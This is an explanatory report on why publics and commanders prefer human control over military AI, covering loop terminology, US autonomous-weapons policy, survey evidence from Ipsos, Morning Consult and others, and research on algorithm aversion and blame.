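# Why Commanders and Publics Prefer Human Control over Military AI

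## What is human control over military AI, and what does it cost?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces build or buy, from software that sorts satellite images and schedules truck repairs to weapons that find and attack targets. Human control over it means, roughly, that people rather than machines make the most important decisions, above all the decision to kill. Researchers who survey citizens, soldiers and senior officers repeatedly find that they prefer such control. The researchers disagree about how strong this preference is, what explains it and whether it would last if the machines improved or a war became desperate. Some of that disagreement arises only because writers define the key terms differently.

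### Software that advises and weapons that attack

Public debate tends to confuse decision-support systems with autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that recommends a target or a course of action, which a human then accepts or rejects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives as examples Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generated target recommendations in Gaza; Ukraine's Delta, which pools data from battlefield sensors; and the American Maven Smart System. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired air force officer Dean Korsak gives the landmine as an early example, which, once laid, cannot tell friend from foe and cannot easily be called back.

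Governments have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The American definitions depend mainly on the human operator's role in choosing targets, not on how sophisticated the system is. A motion sensor wired to a gun can therefore count as an autonomous weapon, while a language model that drafts a list of a thousand targets for officers to approve does not.

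*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disputes that boundary, arguing that software that fuses sensor data and picks targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The argument has some merit, because if an officer approves every item on a machine's list after a glance, the machine has in practice selected the targets. But the distinction is still worth keeping because the worry about advice software is that humans will rubber-stamp its recommendations, while the worry about autonomous weapons is that no human will be involved at the time of the attack.

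### One strike, three arrangements

Specialists describe the human's place relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking. The target might be a truck carrying a rocket launcher at the edge of a village.

With a human in the loop, the strike might run much like the American process described in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A computer-vision model picks out the truck in live drone video and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks the label. A user then selects the truck as a target, and the software ranks the aircraft and guns within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The request goes up the chain of command, and a unit fires only if an officer approves it. The drone's camera then shows what happened.

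When the human is on the loop, the system detects and ranks targets in the same way, but it fires by itself after, say, twenty seconds unless a supervisor stops it. The attack no longer needs anyone's approval, so it goes ahead even if the supervisor is looking at another screen or notices the children next to the truck only after twenty-five seconds.

With the human out of the loop, a commander sends an armed drone over a few square kilometres, set to destroy any rocket launcher it finds in the next two hours. When the drone finds a truck carrying one, it attacks without needing a radio link, which is a large part of the appeal where the enemy is jamming signals. The commander chose the type of target, the area and the time period, but no person decided to attack that particular truck.

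A July 2026 article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, matches the first arrangement roughly to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and the second to what it calls operator-supervised ones. Writers use the terms loosely, though. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), a study of senior American officers, applies "on the loop" to humans who supervise an algorithm's recommendations. Other writers would call those humans "in the loop" if they had to approve each recommendation. Before comparing numbers from different surveys, it helps to check what respondents were told.

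### Tactical and strategic decisions

Tactical decisions concern single fights and strikes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls one from August 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement and its machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos gave permission to fire. They fired on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that cross-checked the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome, but still argues that a person should make the call in close ground combat.

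Strategic decisions concern whether to go to war, escalate or stop. In October 1962, President Kennedy and a small group of advisers had to choose between bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba and blockading the island, and an error could have meant nuclear war. At this level, AI would mostly be used to advise leaders. Lushenko reports that some experts call AI on the battlefield "autonomy in motion" and AI in the war room "autonomy at rest," and that service members distinguish between the two. The operational level, where campaigns are planned, falls between battlefield and strategic decisions and matters less for the argument over control.

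### Trust and its failures

Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. This definition concerns performance and leaves out whether it is right for a machine to do the job, which many people have strong views about.

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how well a system performs. Lushenko lists the phrase as one of several names for trust in general, but the narrower sense is more useful because people can trust a bad system or distrust a good one, and psychologists worry about both errors. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's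 advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Someone with strong automation bias will show little aversion to the machine, but someone without the bias is not necessarily averse and may simply use the machine well. Wanting human control is also different from aversion. A person can consistently believe that a machine identifies targets better than any lieutenant and still want the lieutenant to decide, because a lieutenant can answer for the result.

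Much of the evidence on these attitudes comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a scenario. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, for example, some respondents read about targeting advice from an algorithm, while others read about the same kind of advice from a human analyst. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be due to chance shows the effect of the change in the scenario.

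### Will it work, and what will rivals do?

Two uncertainties lie behind most arguments for keeping a human in charge, and they are easy to confuse.

The first is about the machine's reliability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability for American agencies as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". It uses a separate term, robustness, for maintaining performance in varied conditions, including ones the designers did not intend. The two are hard to separate in war, because the enemy is trying to create conditions that nobody tested. An early Pentagon list of reasons why an autonomous weapon might fail, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes jamming, spoofing and decoys. It therefore makes sense to let "reliability" cover robustness too.

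The second is about other states and concerns strategic stability, which means that rival powers have little reason to strike first or escalate. A machine that works superbly can still damage it. If one country fields a system that never fails to find a rival's mobile missile launchers, the rival has a reason to fire its missiles early, for fear of quickly losing them. The better the system works, the stronger that reason becomes. Conversely, a faulty image classifier in a campaign against insurgents may get the wrong people killed without affecting stability between the great powers.

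More testing reduces the first uncertainty but does little for the second, which depends on what rivals believe and how they respond. The two can overlap in a crisis, when a rival mistakes a malfunction for an attack, but the malfunction and the misreading are still separate problems. An officer who says "not yet" to military AI could have either uncertainty in mind, though only the first goes away as the technology matures.

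### The price in speed and staff

Human control takes time and people. The most commonly cited figure comes from the Maven Smart System, targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps' targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

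That hundred-to-one difference reflects the drudgery that software took over before and after a strike was approved, not the effect of keeping humans involved. Under Maven, a request to strike still went to the chain of command for approval. Hardly anyone who wants a human to decide on killing also wants humans to do the drudgery. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people in the older process spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and about 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, recalled staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

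The comparison is also inexact. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the 20 people worked in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco's team relied heavily on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors involved in the programme, and watched one exercise. Claims about speed vary more than the staffing figure does, though they may not measure the same thing. Kahn and colleagues say the corps cut the time it needs to target accurately a hundredfold, while an anonymous official cited by CSIS put the gain at tenfold from computer vision and a further fivefold from language models.

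For the cost of approval itself, some arithmetic is more informative. According to Probasco, army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make a thousand decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. The number of people needed to make them is the number of decisions per hour, times the minutes each one takes, divided by sixty. At one minute per decision that is about 17 people working without a pause. At five minutes it is about 83. A single officer trying to do it alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. At lower rates the burden is modest: the first day of the 2026 war against Iran, when US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, works out at some 42 an hour, which four officers could cover at five minutes apiece. (A careful approval involves more than one person's five minutes, so the true numbers are higher, but they would grow in the same way.)

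Human control therefore causes little delay when strikes are few and much more when they come fast. When collecting data took 97 percent of the time, removing human judgment would have saved almost nothing. Once software does the collecting, judgment takes most of the time that is left, and a commander in a hurry will look there next to save time. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 already feared that human checks could not keep up with AI targeting.

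### What US policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also have been shown to work under realistic conditions, and the people who use them must follow the law of war. The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools or systems that are not weapons, and on a plain reading that last exception excludes software that only gives advice.

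The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, explains this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive calls for an "appropriate level" of human judgment, but Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the original nor the revision makes clear what that level is or who determines it. The vagueness can be defended on practical grounds. A rule strict enough for a strike on a village would forbid a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because no one has time to approve each shot. But the vagueness also makes it hard for critics to show that the Pentagon has broken the rule.

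On June 5, 2026, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 wording remains the version to use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted, in a draft defence bill, to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not detail what such judgment would look like. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare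 Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Campaigners and a number of governments prefer another standard, meaningful human control, which means control by a person who understands the system, can intervene in time and can be held responsible. Lushenko notes that people often use the two phrases interchangeably and that neither has much international consensus behind it. But the two standards can give different answers, as in the case of the drone that hunts rocket launchers for two hours. A commander who knew the drone's test record, judged the area free of civilians and chose to launch it has exercised judgment, which could satisfy the American standard. If nobody can call the drone off when a school bus pulls up beside the truck, there is no meaningful human control, however good the commander's judgment was at launch.

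America's allies do not all use its wording. Britain's Ministry of Defence, which Lushenko quotes, speaks of meaningful human control exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement", which draws on both positions. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 did not settle the matter. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia led to a weakened agreement that left open whether any future rules would be binding.

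## How much human control do publics say they want?

Most people tell pollsters they want a good deal of human control over military AI, but how much they want depends heavily on the question. In February 2026, nearly four in five Americans said that a human should always have the final say before anyone uses lethal force. Yet in a nine-country survey under way the same month, the average respondent in eight of the countries, including the United States, leaned towards rating as appropriate a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

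### American polls in early 2026

On February 25, 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 percent wanted a human always to make the final decision on lethal force, including 81 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans. Seventy-five percent said AI is not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

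Of the two answers, "always" and "not yet," only the second should fade as the software gets better. But at least 54 percent of the sample must have agreed with both statements, since 79 percent agreed with one and 75 percent with the other. Because of this overlap, the poll can't show how many of the 79 percent would change their minds if the software improved.

Morning Consult's memo does not give the exact wording of those two questions, but other answers in the same poll show that wording can greatly affect the results. When asked to choose a policy, 21 percent of respondents wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49 percent wanted research without deployment, and 13 percent opposed any research. Yet 71 percent agreed that the United States should research and develop such weapons to understand them and to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it never deployed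 them. That statement included an argument for developing the weapons. Among Republicans, 79 percent agreed with it, but only 48 percent said the country must develop the weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries, while 34 percent preferred a ban because the weapons are too dangerous and unethical. The questions differ somewhat, but the 31-point gap suggests that many people will accept an argument when they are not given the opposing one.

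The poll also came while the Pentagon was threatening the AI company Anthropic over the limits it had set on military use of its models, but 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Many of them were probably giving a first reaction to a subject they had hardly considered.

In early March, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults a similar question for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on AI. Seventy-five percent agreed that decisions to use lethal force in war should "involve meaningful human judgment" and not be "left entirely to AI systems" (Rocco, 2026, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*). ARI had a stake in the answer, since its president and head of policy had signed a letter the week before urging Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

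The ARI statement is easy to agree with because it requires only that human judgment be involved, and the alternative is to leave everything to the machine. The drone sent to hunt rocket launchers for two hours might meet that requirement, though no human makes the final decision on each truck. Anyone who wants a human to make every final decision should also agree with ARI's milder statement, so ARI's figure should be at least as high as ITIF's, but it was four points lower. Different samples and answer options might explain the gap, but respondents seem to react to the general sense of such a question and pay little attention to the distinctions that matter so much to diplomats. The two polls are good evidence that most Americans do not want to hand killing over to machines entirely, but poor evidence on whether they want a human to approve each strike or merely be able to stop it.

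### The Ipsos polls, 2017 to 2024

Polls from outside the United States go back further. The longest series comes from the market research company Ipsos, which questioned 18,795 adults in 26 countries in late 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019), 61 percent opposed using such weapons in war, 22 percent supported it and 17 percent were unsure. Opposition was 56 percent in January 2017, but Human Rights Watch (2019) noted a slight revision to the question between the two polls, so the five-point rise may not reflect a change in opinion.

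The pollsters first told people that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons. They then explained that the weapons differ from current drones, for which humans select the targets, and asked how people felt about using them. This wording is fairly neutral, although mentioning a moral review hints that something may be wrong.

India was the only country where supporters of autonomous weapons outnumbered opponents, by 50 percent to 37, and in Israel the two sides tied at 41. Hostile neighbours alone do not explain these results, because South Korea has a very hostile neighbour and 74 percent of South Koreans were opposed. In the United States, 52 percent were opposed and 24 percent in favour. Ipsos cautions that its online samples in India, China and several other countries are more affluent and connected than the general population.

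Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons and allowed more than one. Sixty-six percent said that letting machines kill crosses a moral line, 54 percent that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45 percent that they could suffer technical failures. Opponents made up 61 percent of the survey, so about 40 percent of all respondents raised the moral objection. That is about half the size of the majority in the ITIF poll who wanted a human always to decide.

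Opposition then held steady. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* again put it at 61 percent in the winter of 2020–21, this time across 28 countries, with 21 percent in support. Opposition rose with age, from 54 percent among people under 35 to 69 percent among those aged 50 to 74. Ipsos polled 20,025 adults in 27 countries for Lex International in the autumn of 2024, but its *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes only the method. It is therefore hard to say whether the drone war in Ukraine has changed these numbers.

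### Six uses of military AI in nine countries

All of these polls asked mainly about weapons that act alone, which are a small part of what armed forces do with AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked about a wider range of military uses. For their study, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, and several turned out to be wrong.

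Respondents rated how appropriate they found six uses of military AI, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three involve lethal force and three do not. Within each set, the AI takes over progressively more of the decision. The last column below is the plain average of the nine national means.

| Use of AI | Type, according to Jungherr and colleagues | UK | US | China | Nine countries |
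|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
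| Suggesting attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, autonomous | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

The autonomous lethal system ranked last in every country. Moving from a human in the loop to full autonomy lowered ratings by only about 0.05 points on average for non-lethal uses, but by about 0.4 points for lethal ones. People evidently object to autonomy mainly when the machine is killing.

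Respondents were also surprisingly relaxed about the other lethal uses. Identifying targets for air strikes, which is roughly what Maven and Lavender do, scored 5.05, just below drones that jam radios. They seem not to share critics' worry that officers will rubber-stamp the targets, or perhaps they assume that the officer will check properly.

The labels in the second column need some care. A system that suggests attack options would usually count as decision support, and the item does not specify who approves the attack or how. Only the last item explicitly rules out human intervention. The survey therefore gives good evidence of how people respond when human involvement is explicitly removed, but much weaker evidence of whether they want a human in the loop or would accept one on the loop.

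The paper also wrongly gives the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, when it is 4. This makes little difference, because every national average in the survey is above 4 except the British average for the autonomous lethal system, which is 3.89.

The same respondents also endorsed a strict principle, which is harder to explain. They overwhelmingly agreed that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. On another seven-point scale, average agreement ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany, with Americans at 6.05. Yet Americans gave the autonomous lethal system 4.31, on the favourable side of the midpoint. Anyone applying the principle consistently should have given it a 1 or a 2.

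The wording of the item probably explains part of the gap. It describes a defence system that destroys "enemy units" on a battlefield and does not mention anyone dying, which may bring to mind a gun shooting down missiles more readily than a drone searching a village. Jungherr and colleagues recognise this, and expect that an offensive weapon would have produced a closer link between moral opposition and the ratings. The averages also leave out some of the strongest opponents. Respondents could say that they were unable to assess a use, and 28.5 percent in France did so for all six, against 6.6 percent in China. People with strong moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely than others to rate none of the six. But these two factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because some people hold a principle and make exceptions to it.

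The article dates the survey to January 2026, but its appendix gives the dates as January 28 to March 2. Fieldwork ended two days before The Washington Post reported that AI was playing a central part in the American campaign against Iran, so the answers cannot reflect that coverage or what followed.

### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues also examined who supports military AI. They averaged each respondent's six ratings into a single score and used a regression to estimate how much that score rises with each attitude when the others stay the same. The perceived benefits of AI in general, such as economic growth and better government planning, had the largest coefficient. For each extra point on the seven-point benefits scale, support for military AI was 0.45 points higher. Hawkishness, meaning a willingness to see military force as necessary or justified, came second at 0.17.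 The coefficients for confidence in the international order and perceived AI risks were both 0.10.

Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had a coefficient of −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is less surprising given that five of the six uses do not involve fully autonomous killing. When the researchers reran the analysis on the autonomous lethal item alone, an increase of one standard deviation in principled opposition (roughly, the typical distance between a respondent and the average) lowered support by 0.17 points. The benefits of AI still mattered about four times as much, at 0.74. This second analysis was not part of the registered plan, but it fits a sensible pattern in which the effect of principled opposition was slightly positive for the three non-lethal uses and moderately negative for the three lethal ones.

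Moral objections may still matter despite this result, because a regression explains why people differ from one another and reveals little about a belief that nearly everyone shares. If most respondents in all nine countries dislike the idea of machines deciding who dies, that could be why the autonomous weapon came last everywhere, but it would barely affect the coefficients. This is only part of the explanation, however, since scores for principled opposition varied at least as much as scores for perceived risk, and perceived risk did predict support.

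Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who fear AI to be warier of giving it to armies, but they were slightly more in favour of it. One explanation they offer is a security dilemma: if AI is dangerous and rivals are building it, going without it looks reckless. Another is that some people think AI is important, and so rate both its dangers and its uses highly. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

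The result for the international order was also the opposite of what the researchers expected. They had reasoned that people who doubt that rules and institutions can keep the peace would want better weapons, but support was higher among those with more faith in international rules. The paper does not really explain this. Perhaps people who trust institutions in general also trust armies to use AI responsibly. Another possibility, which would explain both unexpected results, is that some respondents tend to pick high numbers whatever the question. Ipsos removed people who gave the same answer down a whole list, but that would not catch those who lean towards high numbers without giving identical answers.

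Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people within them. Distrust of Russia was associated with somewhat higher support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India, and results in Ukraine in particular could be quite different.

### Carpenter and Horowitz on the public conscience

People may reject autonomous killing in principle but tolerate a particular system, which leaves it unclear which answer is their real view. Two American political scientists argued over almost exactly this question in 2016. The question also mattered legally, because Human Rights Watch had invoked the Martens clause in its case for a ban. The clause, a passage in the 1899 Hague Convention, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule covers a practice. If the public finds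 killer robots abhorrent, the argument goes, that is a reason to regard them as unlawful.

Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested the claim in 2013 with a survey of 1,000 Americans. *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reports that a majority across the political spectrum opposed such weapons. In total, 55 percent were opposed, including 39 percent strongly opposed, and nearly 20 percent were unsure. Carpenter (2013) found the highest opposition among active-duty troops. The survey asked people how they felt and then to explain why in their own words. In a later article for Good Authority, a political science site, Carpenter argued that anyone who appeals to the public conscience should be prepared to measure it in this way.

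In 2016 Horowitz, who would later work on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added an experiment. One group answered the question alone. Other groups first read scenarios in which, for example, the weapons would protect American troops, were more effective than the alternatives, or were no more effective. Among those who answered the question alone, 48 percent were opposed and 38 percent in favour, much as Carpenter would have predicted. Support rose when the scenario made the weapons seem more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

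Carpenter objected on the Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, that people usually give the answer a leading question invites. Worse, the scenarios were one-sided. None described a weapon that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians, although respondents had raised both fears unprompted in 2013. More fundamentally, Carpenter argued that Horowitz had not measured conscience at all. Some people will endorse torture if a pollster tells them that a bomb is ticking and torture works, but this shows only that they can set aside a moral belief under pressure, not that they never had one.

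Horowitz replied that the study had never claimed to measure conscience directly, and that every question is framed in some way. He argued that answers to a question without context don't show whether people object to autonomy or to weapons in general. Most people also know little about the subject, so they will form their views as politicians, generals and campaigners argue about it, and scenarios imitate those arguments. He answered the charge of bias by saying that Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed, so the informative test was whether favorable information about the weapons would change their minds. If it hadn't, he said, that would have been strong evidence for Carpenter's side.

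In a comment below the reply, Carpenter accepted survey experiments as a method but did not accept the conclusion drawn from Horowitz's experiment. Carpenter argued that the laws of war weigh military necessity against humanity, while Horowitz's scenarios had told people only about military necessity.

Carpenter seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow legal point. An objection can be moral even if people drop it when their own soldiers are in danger. The reasons people gave in 2013 support this, since opponents tended to cite ethical principles, while supporters mostly wanted to protect American forces and seldom mentioned sparing civilians. But Horowitz is right on a point that matters more for policy, which is that a ten-point lead for opponents, among people who have barely thought about the matter, is weak support for claims about the conscience of mankind. A government that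 wanted these weapons would tell its citizens that the weapons save soldiers' lives, rather than ask for their opinion without any context.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann gave people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China information about targeting risks such as misidentification. Respondents reacted to the risks similarly in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

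## Why do people object to a machine deciding whom to kill?

The most common reason opponents of autonomous weapons gave Ipsos was that letting machines kill crosses a moral line, but this doesn't explain why they think so. Researchers have proposed several explanations: people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a human's, they think moral decisions need a mind, they want someone to blame, they think killing by machine degrades the victim, or they are unfamiliar with the technology. Several of these could be true of the same person. The differences matter because some of the explanations imply that better weapons would win people over, while others imply that they would not.

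### Errors that people forgive in humans

The idea that people lose faith in a machine faster than in a human comes largely from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), whose experiments did not involve war. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done. They knew that a statistical model could make predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answer after each one. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus of up to $10.

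People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's on this task, and 90 to 97 percent larger on another, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own mistakes lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

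Some of this leniency is probably towards oneself. In the last study, participants chose between the model and another person, which is closer to the position of a citizen judging an officer. After they saw the errors, their confidence fell from 3.11 to 2.79 in the person and from 3.30 to 2.86 in the model. Seeing the model's errors still made participants less likely to choose it, while seeing the person's errors had no reliable effect on their choice.

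Later work supports the narrow finding about errors. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), Prahl and Van Swol also found in 2017 that people rely less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err. Berger and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people expect too much of algorithms at first and doubt that algorithms can learn from mistakes.

The broader claim that people dislike algorithms has less support. MIT's *How we really judge AI* contrasts the 2015 result with a 2019 paper in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a human's. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. People favoured AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to treat each case individually.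 Otherwise they favoured humans, by 0.50 standard deviations.

The error account does not explain why many people already oppose autonomous weapons, since most people who answer polls about them have never seen one do anything. The account predicts that people will trust a machine until they see it fail, and the participants who had seen no predictions did have more confidence in the model than in humans. It is better at predicting how the public would react to a notorious malfunction.

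People also seem to object more when the stakes are higher. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes an abstract describing two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel worked with a replica of a real targeting system. The participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. They may have feared a serious error, or felt that a machine should not make such a decision.

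### A decision-maker without a mind

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, argue that people object to these decisions because they think moral decisions require a complete mind. In their account, a complete mind has both agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. People see some agency in machines but almost no experience. If this account is right, people will object to a machine's decision even when a human would have made the same decision with the same result.

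In the military test of this idea, 242 people in the United States and Canada read about an American drone over Baghdad that spots a man matching the description of a known terrorist in a crowded suburb. Half read that a colonel decides to fire, and half that an autonomous computer system does. In both versions, the missile misses the terrorist and kills four children on their way to school. Participants then rated how acceptable it was for the colonel or the computer to make such decisions. The colonel averaged 2.97 out of 5 and the computer 1.69, a gap of more than one standard deviation.

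The scenario described the colonel as compassionate and the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which could have prompted the answer. So Bigman and Gray repeated the experiment without those descriptions. The gap shrank only slightly, to 2.77 versus 1.65.

They then added a version in which the strike succeeds, killing the terrorist and causing only minor injuries to a few civilians. On average, ratings were 0.71 points higher when the strike succeeded than when it killed four children. Ratings were 1.63 points higher when the colonel made the decision than when the computer did, so who decided affected the ratings more than twice as much as the outcome did.

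This result is hard to reconcile with the view that people worry only about accidents, but it doesn't refute it. Participants were rating whether the computer should make such decisions, and one successful strike is poor evidence of how reliable the computer would be in later ones, so some may have been thinking of future failures.

The evidence that people object because the machine seems to lack a mind is weaker than the evidence that they object at all. Participants rated CompNet's capacity to feel at 1.16 out of 5 and the colonel's at 3.28. When Bigman and Gray adjusted for perceived thinking and feeling, most of the difference in acceptability disappeared. But they could randomly assign only the decider, and participants formed their own beliefs about its mind. Someone who disliked the computer for another reason might also have rated its mind lower, particularly as the questions about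 mind came after the question about acceptability.

A more direct test gave this explanation little support. In a medical scenario, a computer decided whether a child should have a risky operation. Some participants heard it describe its emotions in an expressive voice, while others heard it deny having any in a flat voice. The expressive version raised the rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unnerves people, and that this cancelled out the benefit. That is plausible, and 1.95 is still a very low score, but the machine's mind may also matter less than the first analysis implied.

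*AI in the Sky* reports three surveys in which people read about an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot that must either strike a terrorist compound and risk a child's life, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. More than 80 percent said the strike should go ahead, whichever agent they had read about. But this counts only people who felt comfortable judging the agent morally, who were 72 percent of those asked about the AI and 51 percent of those asked about the drone. People who accept a machine as a moral agent apparently hold it to the same rules as a pilot, but a large minority don't accept it as one, roughly as Bigman and Gray would expect.

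### Someone to blame

One possible explanation is that people want a human to decide so that a human can be held accountable for the result. If a lieutenant kills a family by mistake, their relatives can demand a court martial, which they couldn't do if a drone had made the decision. If so, people's objections should grow stronger as a machine takes over more of the decision.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied the degree of autonomy, from full human control to full machine autonomy, and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. As the machine became more autonomous, respondents blamed the operator less. Interpersonal trust, the kind people normally place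 in another person, also declined, but trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

That last result counts against the idea that people object mainly to performance. These Americans did not think an autonomous system was much less reliable than one under human control, but they had less of the kind of trust in it that people have in a colleague. This is consistent with the Morning Consult poll in which most people called AI not yet reliable enough, since a person can believe that about every drone, whoever controls it. But it suggests that "not reliable enough" is partly a convenient way to express some other discomfort.

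The experiments show that people blamed the operator less when the machine was in charge, but not that they wanted someone to blame. They may have shifted the blame to a commander or a manufacturer, or concluded that nobody was at fault. A government that feared public anger might even welcome the change. The Ipsos poll is better evidence that people mind a lack of accountability, since more than half of opponents objected that the weapons would be unaccountable, though respondents could tick that reason on a list without much thought.

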